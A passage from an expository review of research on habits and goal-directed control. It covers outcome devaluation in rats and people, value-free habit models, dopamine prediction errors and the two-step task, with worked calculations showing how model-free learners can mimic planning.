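Rescorla got a different result. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats avoided the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, traced the disagreement to a difference in equipment. In the earlier Cambridge experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Pairing the food with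 illness had always reduced flap-pushing immediately, whether or not the rats tasted the food again. Rescorla's boxes had no flap, so pressing the lever was the last action before the food.

To test this idea, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After a single session with sucrose, half the rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the drink. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats, but performed the first just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but made no further difference to the second.

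When the experimenters let the rats earn sucrose again, those that had become ill right after drinking it quickly performed both actions less. If the test had included sucrose from the start, the difference between the actions might have disappeared too quickly to detect.

Balleine and colleagues think that two kinds of motivation are involved. Actions near the food depend partly on *Pavlovian* motivation, the pull that a cue acquires by accompanying a reward, which can change as soon as the animal's condition does. Actions further from the food depend on the food's value, which the animal has learned by consuming it.

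Robinson and Berridge showed in 2013 that rats' response to a cue can change suddenly. They repeatedly inserted a lever into a rat's cage and then squirted an intensely salty solution into the rat's mouth. The rats found the solution disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to give the rats a strong appetite for salt, which was new to them. The next time the lever appeared, the rats hurried to it and began sniffing and nibbling it, although they had not yet tasted salt while craving it. Touching the lever had never produced the solution, so the rats were responding to a cue rather than repeating an action that had been rewarded.

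Cached values can't explain this, because the rats had had only bad experiences with the salty solution. The cue must have reminded them of something about the saltiness of what followed, and their current need must have changed what saltiness was worth. But the kind of planner that Balleine and Dickinson describe can't easily explain it either, because the rats in their experiments had to relearn a food's value after each change in need. An animal's behaviour can therefore follow an outcome's current worth without the animal choosing an action for its consequences. The same could be true of the older experiment in which salt-deprived rats pressed more on a lever that had once earned sodium.

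### The search for habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) seemed to have shown the overtraining effect in people. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed keys for two snacks, each paired with a different abstract picture on the screen. After one or three days of training, they ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

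Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. De Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to strengthen people's habits with longer training, two of them using a task much like Tricomi's. Pool and colleagues ran a version in several laboratories and found that people reduced their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts after short and long training. Gera and colleagues went back to testing volunteers in a scanner, in case the stress of the original setting had mattered, and found almost the same thing.

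Pool's and Gera's groups both then looked at individuals and found that most people had barely adjusted their pressing, even after a single day of training. They concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that two more days can't add much. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned, so they could have been saving it for later. They could also have stopped eating before they were full because someone was watching, or pressed because they were bored.

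Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, worth equal amounts of money. They trained 107 students, 55 for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. The students then read that there was a crisis and that earning one of the two treasures would now reduce their payment. They rated how pleasant they found each treasure and returned to the task, which no longer showed them any winnings.

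Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for the treasure that now cost money. A statistical procedure sorted the students by how much they had adjusted and placed 71 of them in a clearly sensitive cluster. This cluster contained 40 of the 52 students with long training and 31 of the 55 with short training, the opposite of the pattern expected if overtraining created habits. The 36 students outside it also mostly pressed less for the costly treasure than for the other.

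Students who adjusted less had rated the costly treasure as less unpleasant before the test, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed data from Pool's and Gera's groups and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between how much the snack had lost its appeal and how much people's pressing changed. Changes in reported hunger did not predict how much their pressing changed.

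These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also expected one cluster of goal-directed students but found two. They also changed more than the strength of the devaluation, since a direct warning about losing money may prompt people to think before they press in a way that a full stomach does not. The snack tasks could therefore have revealed some real habits that the warning suppressed. Still, their results make it hard to classify someone as acting from habit without first checking that the person no longer wanted the outcome.

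Contingency degradation avoids the problem, because the outcome keeps its value. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used it in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students. A shape on the screen told the students which key they could press, once a second, for coins. The researchers describe the contingency by the difference between two probabilities:

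ΔP = P(coins | press) − P(coins | no press)

During training, a press brought coins with probability 0.6 and waiting never did, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, a press still brought coins with probability 0.6, but waiting now brought them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and the students did better by not pressing. In the first experiment, one shape appeared in 24 two-minute blocks of training over three days and another in only 6.

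The extra training made almost no difference. In the first experiment, students pressed in 90% of the available seconds for the overtrained shape and 88% for the other. During the test, these figures fell to 38% and 36%. In the largest experiment, they were 40% and 38%. The students who kept pressing also tended to believe that pressing still helped. If so, they were acting on a mistaken belief about the task rather than out of habit.

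Even so, model-free learning could also reduce pressing in this test. A learner that always pressed would never stop, because pressing still earns what it did before and so produces no new prediction error. But the students had not been pressing in about a tenth of the available seconds, or roughly twelve seconds in each two-minute block. If they cached a value for waiting, coins that arrived in those seconds could quickly raise it above the value of pressing. A student who presses less might therefore be using a corrected world model, or might have relearned two cached values. The experiments show that overtraining did not make people rigid, but they do not show that people were planning.

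Molinero and colleagues suspect that the tests are too easy for people, who can hold back a response when they have time to think. Better evidence of habits comes from experiments that limit this time. Hardwick and colleagues trained people extensively to match responses to symbols and then changed some of the matches. People made the old response by mistake when they had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Luque and colleagues found that after three days of training, overtrained responses were harder to replace with the correct ones when people had half a second to respond, but not when they had four seconds. So people do seem to form habits in the laboratory within a few days, but ordinary devaluation tests usually miss them because people have time to override them.

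### Whether a habit is a cached value

Computational accounts usually explain a habit as a high value that the animal has stored for an action. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) proposed instead that habits involve no values. In their account, which resembles Thorndike's law of exercise, an action becomes habitual in a situation because the animal has often done it there, whether or not it was rewarded.

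In their model, each action has a habit strength H, which changes after every choice:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1 if the animal chose a, otherwise 0, − H(s, a)]

The habit-strength rule does not include reward. Suppose the habit strength of pressing is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the rat presses but gets no pellet. The habit strength rises to 0.55 because the rat pressed again. A cached value of 0.5 would instead fall to 0.45, if nothing else of value followed.

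A learner with only this rule would repeat whatever it happened to do first. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig therefore combine it with a goal-directed controller that learns which outcomes follow from which actions. This controller selects useful actions at first, and habits form as those choices are repeated. The controller has more influence when outcomes depend strongly on actions, while habits gain influence as they strengthen. The model can thus produce insensitivity to devaluation after long training and on interval schedules, where extra presses bring little extra reward.

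Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, also let repetition alone strengthen habits, but their model has no separate process that divides control. Instead, a preference for each action builds up over a fraction of a second until one reaches a threshold. Habit strength sets where each preference starts, and the animal's goals determine how fast it grows. The preference for a strongly habitual action starts close to the threshold, so the animal can choose that action before its goals have much influence. The animal rarely considers food that has lost its value, and pressing gains little further support. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the classic devaluation results in simulations. Their model also fits the finding that people fall back on old responses when hurried and correct themselves when they have more time.

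Researchers have since found a brain signal that looks like the one these habits would need. The bracketed term in the rule for H is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly its habits predicted it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, recorded dopamine in mice that had learned to match movements to sounds. At the back of the striatum, dopamine activity during movement followed this error and not the value of the reward. When the researchers manipulated the signal, they found that it strengthened the connection between a sound and the movement the mouse made in response.

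Dopamine can also carry information about events that have no value for the animal without building habits. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue follows another before either was linked to food. Dopamine release in two other parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. Knowing which cue follows which is a simple part of a world model, so a dopamine signal that does not depend on value could support planning as easily as habit. Researchers therefore have to test what the signal changes in each case.

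Someone who identifies habits with cached values can reply that repetition doesn't explain how an animal finds a rewarding action in the first place. Greenstreet and colleagues accept this. In their modelling, action prediction errors could produce reward-guided learning only alongside ordinary reward prediction errors, and they suggest that the value-free signal stabilises associations once reward has selected them. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig attribute that selection to the goal-directed controller, but a brain that computes reward prediction errors could well use those errors to train actions directly. A defender of model-free control could add that policy-gradient learners also act without stored values. Those learners' tendencies to act still depend on past reward, however, while habits on the value-free account do not.

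The result of the omission test with head-fixed mice is compatible with both accounts. For an hour, each press delayed the drink, yet the overtrained mice pressed more than the others. If repetition alone strengthens a habit, every useless press would have helped to maintain it. A cached value with a low learning rate would have fallen slowly, which would also have kept the mice pressing.

Overtraining does not distinguish the two accounts either. With the learning rate of 0.1 used here, both a cached value and a habit strength come very close to their final levels within about fifty presses if the animal presses every time and the reward is steady. Neither would change much between the hundredth reward and the five-hundredth, when the rats in Adams's experiment became insensitive to devaluation. Both accounts therefore need a further assumption to explain why control shifts so late.

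A more direct test would be to make an animal perform one of two equally rewarded actions much more often than the other in the same situation, for example by often offering it only one lever. The two actions would end up with the same cached value but different habit strengths. If the animal later favoured the more practised action, and kept doing so after the outcome lost its value, reward could not explain the preference.

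## The two-step task and the mixture it found in human choices

A devaluation test measures a person's behavior once, briefly, after training. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, point out that such a test can't distinguish strong habits from weak planning and reveals little about how the person learned the action. The two-step task let Daw and colleagues look for both kinds of control on every trial, while people were still learning.

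### Two choices and a coin

Seventeen adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. In each trial, the player first chose between two boxes marked with Tibetan characters, called A and B here. This choice led to one of two other pairs of boxes, and the player then picked a box from that pair. The second box contained either a coin or nothing.

```
A  -- 7 times in 10 -->  pair a  -->  pick a box  -->  coin or nothing
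A  -- 3 times in 10 -->  pair b  -->  pick a box  -->  coin or nothing
B  -- 7 times in 10 -->  pair b  -->  pick a box  -->  coin or nothing
B  -- 3 times in 10 -->  pair a  -->  pick a box  -->  coin or nothing
```

The step from a first box to its usual pair is a *common transition*, and the step to the other pair is a *rare transition*. The probabilities of these transitions stayed the same throughout. Each of the four second-stage boxes had its own chance of containing a coin, and that chance drifted at random between 25% and 75%, usually by two or three percentage points per trial, so players had to keep learning. Players knew from the instructions that each first box led mainly to one pair, but not which pair. They also practised for 50 trials with different symbols.

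Model-based and model-free learners behave the same way at the second stage, because a coin appears or fails to appear immediately and both can learn how often each box pays. They differ in how they use that experience the next time they make the first choice. Suppose a player picks A, reaches pair b by a rare transition and wins a coin. A model-free learner that credits the coin to A becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of how often the winning box in pair b pays, and becomes more likely to pick B because B leads to that pair more often.

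If a coin follows a common transition, both learners favor choosing A again, because A was rewarded and is also the best way back to the box that had the coin. The learners respond differently only after rare transitions.

### One trial in numbers

The arithmetic is easier with one box per pair, an arrangement that Gillan and colleagues later used. Suppose that box a is worth 0.5 and box b is worth 0.4, where a coin counts as 1. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, write out the planner's calculation, which weights the value of each second-stage state by the probability of reaching it. This gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43 for B. The planner picks A, box b appears by a rare transition, and it pays a coin. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of b rises halfway from 0.4 to 1, which is 0.7. The planner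 then recalculates:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

Both values have risen, but B's has risen more, so the planner switches.

Suppose a direct-reinforcement learner starts with the same values, 0.47 for A and 0.43 for B. It updates only the box it chose, using the coin itself, so A's value rises to 0.47 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.47) = 0.735. B stays at 0.43, and the learner picks A again.

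Daw and colleagues expected people to combine the two strategies. Their *hybrid model* runs both learners in parallel and takes a weighted average of their values:

Q = w × Q(planner) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. The median across the 17 players was 0.39. At that weight, A is worth 0.39 × 0.56 + 0.61 × 0.735 = 0.667 and B is worth 0.39 × 0.64 + 0.61 × 0.43 = 0.512. The mixture therefore stays with A, though by a smaller margin than the pure model-free learner. It would favor B on this trial, as the planner does, only if w were above about 0.79.

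The model doesn't always pick the option with the higher value. It converts the gap between the values into a probability of repeating the first choice:

p(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (gap + ρ)))

Here the gap is the value of the box chosen last time minus the value of the other box, β sets how closely choices follow the values, and ρ is a bonus for repeating a choice regardless of reward. The medians were 5.19 for β and 0.11 for ρ. The table shows what the mixture would do after each of the four things that can follow a choice of A. The percentages are only an illustration, because they combine medians from different people.

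| After choosing A | Gap for the planner | Gap for direct reinforcement | Gap for the mixture | Mixture's chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 0.140 | 0.305 | 0.241 | 86% |
| Rare transition, coin | −0.080 | 0.305 | 0.155 | 80% |
| Common transition, no coin | −0.060 | −0.195 | −0.142 | 46% |
| Rare transition, no coin | 0.120 | −0.195 | −0.072 | 55% |

The mixture stays more often after a coin than after no coin, as direct reinforcement predicts. After a coin, it also stays more often if the transition was common than if it was rare, and after no coin this pattern reverses. The reversal is an *interaction* between reward and transition, which direct reinforcement doesn't produce because it ignores how the player got to the coin.

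Model-free learning can also pass values back one step at a time, as Q-learning does. A's value then first moves towards the value of the box it led to, and the coin affects it only on later trials. The hybrid model allows for both forms through a parameter λ, which ranges from 0 for pure value-passing to 1 for direct reinforcement and had a median of 0.57. With that median, A's value in the worked trial would rise to 0.47 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.47) + 0.5 × 0.57 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.606. The increase is smaller than before, but the model-free learner still stays with A.

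### How people chose

Winning a coin made players more likely to repeat their first choice, and more so after a common transition than after a rare one. Both effects were highly significant across the group. Players also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened, which is why the model includes a bonus for repetition.

Participants varied widely. Seven of the 17 showed both effects, seven showed only the effect of reward, and three showed only the interaction. For the middle half of participants, the weight on planning ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

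Daw and colleagues then tested whether a simpler model would fit the choices as well. For the group, the hybrid model fitted much better than pure planning or pure model-free learning, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. For individuals, a standard statistical test favoured the hybrid over pure planning in 14 people, but over pure model-free learning in only five. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that planning influenced the group's choices, but it doesn't show that each player used a mixture.

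The model assumes a fixed blend on every trial, so a weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that people planned on 39% of trials. Someone who alternated between the two strategies could also end up with an intermediate weight. The weight also varies between samples. The median was 0.43 among the men tested in *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (Friedel, Koch and colleagues, 2014) and 0.70 in the highly educated sample of Sjoerds and colleagues. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports a mean of 0.63 in people with alcohol use disorder, with no clear relation to how severe the disorder was.

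The mixture also appears in much larger samples. Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, turned the task into a phone game about shooting diamonds. Players chose between two containers of balls, one mostly pink and the other mostly purple, so drawing the less common colour from a container was a rare transition. Some balls exploded as they left the cannon, and the chance of this drifted separately for each colour. Among 5,005 members of the public, the researchers found both the effect of reward and the interaction. Players with higher planning scores also got more working balls, but the researchers found no clear advantage from stronger model-free learning.

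When 423 people played the phone game again, usually within a week, their first and second planning scores agreed moderately well, with a reliability of 0.63. Among 57 people who also did a standard version of the task, the correlation between the two planning scores was only 0.40. The average score was also lower when each container gave its main colour 70% of the time (0.22) than when it did so 80% of the time (0.30). A person's score therefore depends partly on the task, so it is risky to compare weights from different experiments.

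### Prediction errors in the striatum

Activity in the *ventral striatum*, the lower part of the striatum, rises and falls with reward prediction errors, and many researchers took it to be the teaching signal of a separate model-free system. Daw and colleagues used brain scans to test this assumption. If it was right, the signal should be unaffected by the transition structure, even in people whose choices took that structure into account.

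The next trial of the worked example shows how to separate the two kinds of prediction. After the coin from box b, the direct-reinforcement learner values A at 0.735 and the planner values it at 0.56. Suppose the player picks A again and reaches box a, worth 0.5. The model-free prediction error is 0.5 − 0.735 = −0.235, while the error based on the planner's prediction is only 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06. Over many trials, the two errors form different patterns, which researchers can compare with the scanner's recordings.

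Daw and colleagues first looked for brain activity that followed the model-free errors, and found it in the ventral striatum on both sides. They then checked whether the difference between the model-based and model-free errors explained any of the remaining activity. It explained some, so the signal appeared to carry both kinds of prediction. The model-based part of the signal was larger in people whose choices relied more on planning, although this relationship accounted for only about 28% of the variation between them.

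A second analysis used activity at the start of each trial, which should reflect how much reward the player expects. This activity was higher if the same choice had just led to a coin. On average, it showed no clear interaction between reward and transition, but the interaction was larger in players who planned more.

Daw and colleagues took these results as evidence against a separate model-free learner. They suggested that the planner's predictions might help train the model-free system, which could then store the planner's output and use it later without planning. This resembles Dyna, except that the training would happen during real rather than simulated experience. It could also explain why damage to one system can leave the other working, since the two could exchange information during learning but still run alone.

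The mixed signal in the brain scans calls for caution. A planner learns transitions and immediate rewards, so it doesn't need the reward prediction errors that the researchers calculated for it. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of activity, not only dopamine. A 2023 re-analysis attributed the mixed signal to flaws in the method.

### Looking ahead at the moment of choice

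An interaction in people's choices can't show when they worked out what to do. They might imagine the second stage before choosing, or they might credit a coin to the right first box as soon as they receive it, so that they don't need to look ahead at the next choice. A later experiment tested whether 20 people were looking ahead.

Some trials began with a choice between two faces, and others with a choice between two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of body parts, and the other face and tool always led to scenes. If a planner chose a face, reached the scenes and won, it would use that experience on the next trial even if that trial began with tools, because one of the tools also leads to scenes. A model-free learner would have separate values for the faces and the tools, so the win would affect only its choice between faces. People carried experience over between faces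 and tools, but a win affected their next choice more when the next trial began with the same kind of picture, so they again appeared to be using both strategies.

The experimenters chose faces, tools, body parts and scenes because each produces a recognisable pattern of brain activity. On a quarter of the trials, players saw two grey boxes instead of the second stage, so any activity related to scenes or body parts was unlikely to be a response to the pictures that normally followed. In people who relied more on planning, the brain areas that respond to scenes and body parts were more active for the category they had chosen to visit than for the other. This relationship remained when the analysis included only trials where the player chose the same destination as on the previous trial, which made the activity less likely to be left over from what people had just seen.

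The experiment also found model-free prediction errors in the *putamen*, another part of the striatum. In this version of the task, a planner always knows which pictures will follow its choice, so it has no prediction error when they appear. A model-free learner can still have one, because what it has learned from the faces may not match what it has learned from the tools. The putamen signal was stronger in people who planned less, and tended to be weaker in people with more activity for future pictures.

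These results connect planning with thinking about the future, but they come from comparing individuals in a small group and do not show that the activity caused the choices. The scanner was also too slow to show how people looked ahead. They might have searched through the possibilities step by step, or they might have retrieved a stored prediction of where each choice leads, as a learner with a successor representation does.

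### When the coins lose their value

The two-step task measures whether people use what they know about transitions when the chances of reward change. Daw and colleagues likened these changes to repeated devaluation, because a change at the second stage should immediately affect the first choice. However, the task changes only the chance of getting a coin, never what the coin is worth to the chooser.

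The task also keeps the transitions fixed, so it doesn't test whether people notice when an action no longer leads where it used to. It requires them to look only one step ahead. Its main measure is open to dispute, because some simulated model-free learners can produce the interaction and fuller instructions can raise people's planning scores.

Gillan and colleagues added the missing devaluation test. In their first experiment, 90 people recruited online played two two-step games, one for gold coins and the other for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the players learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would earn them nothing. They then had ten more chances to respond in each game, without seeing the results. Players sensitive to the outcome should have stopped paying to play for the worthless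 coins.

The researchers also checked whether people still wanted those coins by giving them four seconds to collect any they liked from a display. On average, they took 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. Most people therefore understood the change, even though many went on paying to play for worthless coins.

The devaluation score was the number of responses in the valuable game minus the number in the worthless one. Many people scored close to 0 or to the maximum of 10. An increase of one standard deviation in the planning score was associated with a devaluation score 1.26 points higher. The same increase in the model-free score was associated with a difference of 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers split the players at the median devaluation score, the less sensitive half had shown no sign of planning during the earlier trials.

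The border of the screen in this experiment was gold or silver, so players could use its colour to decide not to respond, without using anything they had learned about the boxes. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people and a single game, in which one second-stage state paid gold coins and the other paid silver. After 150 ordinary trials, one state paid 90% of the time and the other 10% for another 50 trials. Most people came to prefer the first-stage box that usually led to the better-paying state. The coins from that state then became worthless, and people made ten choices without feedback. Again, those with higher planning scores were more likely to change their choice, and the model-free score made no clear difference.

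These experiments provide more direct evidence than the original task that planning keeps actions tied to what their outcomes are worth. They are still correlational, so the link between the two parts might arise because attentive people do well on both. To address this, the researchers counted how often each person had failed a quiz on the instructions, and the link remained after they accounted for these failures.

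The lack of a link between model-free learning and habits is harder to interpret. If habits are cached values, people who learn more from direct reward should presumably be more prone to them. Gillan and colleagues suggest that habits may be a default that planning overrides, so that the strength of planning determines who avoids them. They also consider that model-free learning may be unrelated to habits, which would fit Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's proposal that habits form through repetition alone. But a null result is weak evidence for either view, and 200 trials may not have been enough training for differences in habit to emerge.

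Friedel and colleagues compared the two-step task with a separate devaluation test. They let people eat chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they no longer enjoyed it, then tested whether they still chose the picture that had earned the matching drink. Among the 13 men who completed both tasks, planning scores correlated with sensitivity to devaluation at 0.71, but a correlation from so few people is very imprecise.

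Sjoerds and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.43 among 25 people. Their participants learned which key to press for each of six pictures, then had to respond quickly while withholding responses to pictures whose outcomes no longer earned points. Visual short-term memory may explain part of the correlation, since people who did better on a memory test also tended to do better on both tasks. People who planned more responded more often when the outcome was still valuable. They were not clearly better at holding back when the outcome was worthless, although that is what a habit should make difficult.

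## Other explanations of the two-step pattern, and versions for animals

Researchers infer planning in the two-step task from the interaction between reward and transition, and model-free learning from the effect of reward alone. Both inferences can be wrong, because a learner that never predicts where its choices lead can produce the interaction, and a planner that has misunderstood the task can produce the effect of reward.

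### Making planning worthwhile

The original task gives players little reason to plan. Akam and colleagues tuned simulated learners to win as many coins as possible. The direct-reinforcement learner won a coin on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, and neither did significantly better than a learner that made its first choice at random. A good first choice makes little difference because the boxes pay at rates that are too similar, and because the first choice too often leads somewhere other than its usual destination.

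Rats and mice often give up on a demanding strategy that brings so little extra reward, and instead alternate between the options or always choose the same one. Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a reduced version of the task, in which each route ended at a single box, a or b. Route A led to box a 80% of the time, and route B led to box b just as often. One box gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the direct-reinforcement learner on 59.4%.

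Unfortunately, the same changes made the direct-reinforcement learner look like a planner. Its choices showed a clear interaction between reward and transition, although its learning rule ignores transitions. To see why, suppose box a is currently the good one, so A is the better first choice. The four possible results then occur at these rates:

| Result of the trial | After choosing A | After choosing B |
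|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 64% | 16% |
| Rare transition, coin | 4% | 16% |
| Common transition, no coin | 16% | 64% |
| Rare transition, no coin | 16% | 4% |

A planner tends to repeat its choice after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. Together, these results make up 80% of the trials on which the learner chose A, but only 20% of those on which it chose B. The learner mostly chooses A when it already values A much more than B, so it will probably choose A again whatever happens. When researchers sort trials by transition and reward, they therefore also unintentionally sort them by how strongly the learner preferred its choice beforehand.

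In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) produced the same false interaction by fixing the boxes' chances of giving a reward at 80% and 20%. The interaction disappeared when they fixed both chances at 50%. It also occurs when the chances of reward change too slowly, because the learner has time to develop a lasting preference.

The planner's pattern can shift as well. If both boxes pay 80% of the time and the planner has learned this, a coin is only slightly better than it expects. With a learning rate of 0.5, a coin raises a box's value by 0.1, while an empty box lowers it by 0.4. Empty boxes therefore affect the planner's next choice more than coins do. An empty box makes the planner less likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition and more likely to repeat it after a rare one, so overall it stays less often after common transitions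 than after rare ones. Feher da Silva and Hare recommend simulating both kinds of learner on any new version of the task before interpreting the results.

Akam and colleagues tested a statistical correction that accounts for whether the previous choice was the better one. It removed the false interaction from the direct-reinforcement learner's choices and left about two thirds of the planner's interaction. In the original task, the false interaction was so weak that they did not think it cast doubt on the human studies.

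### Fixed rules that imitate planning

The correction doesn't help if the learner divides up the task differently from the experimenter. Animals readily learn that a light or a tone tells them which action will pay, and the result of the last trial can serve as that kind of signal. Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that uses it, which they call the *reward-as-cue* agent. It treats the first choice as arising in one of four situations, depending on which box it reached last time and whether it found a coin. In each situation it keeps separate cached values for A and B, and updates them by ordinary model-free learning. It eventually settles on a fixed rule:

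| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Coin in box a | A |
| No coin in box a | B |
| Coin in box b | B |
| No coin in box b | A |

Suppose the agent picks A, reaches box b by a rare transition and finds a coin. Under the rule, it picks B next, as it would if it were planning. But it has learned only that B tends to yield a coin after a coin in box b, not that B usually leads to box b.

The rule also wins more coins than direct reinforcement does. In the reduced task, the last result points to the better first choice 80% of the time, because the good box holds a coin on 80% of visits and the bad one is empty on 80%. The better choice wins a coin with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the worse one with probability 0.32. The agent should therefore win on about 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61 of trials, or slightly fewer because the rule is less accurate just after a swap. The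 agent never has to revise its values when the boxes swap. An animal that has done thousands of trials could turn such a rule into a habit.

Analyzing the effects of earlier trials distinguishes this agent from a planner. The agent's next choice depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's choice also depends on earlier trials, with gradually less weight on older ones.

The *latent-state* agent also passes that check. It assumes that one of two hidden conditions always holds, "box a is good" or "box b is good", and uses each result to update their probabilities. If it starts with even odds, finding a coin in box a raises the probability that a is good to 80%. A second coin there raises it to about 94%, and finding box a empty on the next visit lowers it back to 80%. Between trials, the agent also allows for a small chance that the boxes have swapped, which pulls these probabilities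 slightly towards 50%. It usually chooses A when a is probably good and B when b is.

This agent earned about as much as the planner in the reduced task, and earlier trials influenced both agents' choices in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. Real data sets are usually much smaller, and real animals are unlikely to follow either model exactly.

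The latent-state agent uses a fact about the world, that one box is good when the other is bad, but it doesn't use predictions of where its actions lead. Akam and colleagues compare it to the successor representation, which also approximates planning with less computation, and suggest treating model-based and model-free learning as the ends of a spectrum.

People in the standard experiments probably don't use these shortcuts. A learner would need to see many changes in reward to discover the rule, but participants play only about 200 trials, and the experimenters explain the transitions first. Gillan and colleagues also found in devaluation experiments that people who planned more were more likely to abandon a choice that led to worthless coins. Someone following a fixed rule from the last result to the next choice would have had no reason to change, because the rule doesn't depend on what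 a coin is worth.

After substantial extra training, people can keep making choices that look planned even while doing a demanding second task. Akam and colleagues suggest that these people may have replaced planning with an estimate of the hidden condition and a stored response to it.

### Planning with a mistaken model

Feher da Silva and Hare found the opposite error while trying to study habits. In their blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, they report that rewards sometimes made participants less likely to repeat a choice, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story. To their surprise, the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

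They then asked whether confused planners could account for the model-free learning in earlier studies. Someone might regard rare transitions as accidents, for example, and pay little attention to what follows them. A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare, with almost the same title, describes a simulated planner with a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. Suppose both boxes are worth 0.5, common transitions happen 70% of the time, and this planner chooses A:

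| After choosing A | Change in the box's value | Change in A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | a rises by 0.4 | +0.16 |
| Rare transition, coin | b rises by 0.1 | −0.04 |
| Common transition, no coin | a falls by 0.4 | −0.16 |
| Rare transition, no coin | b falls by 0.1 | +0.04 |

A coin raises A's advantage by 0.06 and an empty box lowers it by 0.06, averaged over the two kinds of transition. Both averages would be zero if the learning rates were equal. The standard analysis treats the difference as a sign of model-free learning, although this learner only plans. Another simulated planner treated one of the first-stage symbols as unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed it. It also looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free control.

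*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences* considers another explanation, that people might plan over whole sequences of actions. A player could treat "A, then the left-hand box" as a single action and track how often it pays. After winning a coin, the player would repeat the sequence, including the choice of A, whichever transition had occurred.

In the new instructions, the story gave a reason for each rare transition. One version involved magic carpets and the other spaceships, with the same probabilities as the original task. According to the poster, which covered 45 people in all, the median weight on planning was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships. The median was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people in a later study with abstract symbols. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concluded that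 well-instructed people show little or no simple model-free influence.

A small effect of reward remained in the spaceship version, but it didn't look model-free. Different pictures could represent the same first choice, and a coin influenced the next choice about as much when the picture changed as when it stayed the same. A learner that had stored the coin's value with the picture would have shown this effect mainly when the same picture returned.

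In a larger replication of the magic-carpet version, with 59 people, the story again encouraged planning, but less strongly, and people's choices still looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free control. Excluding those who had answered a question about the task wrongly made no meaningful difference. Another 59 people played a version in which the boxes stayed in fixed positions instead of randomly swapping sides. Reward affected their choices more, as it should if people link a picture to a particular movement. However, the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test, and the weights on planning were almost the same in the two groups. Misunderstanding can therefore explain some of the apparent model-free learning in people, but probably not all of it.

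### Knowing the structure and using it

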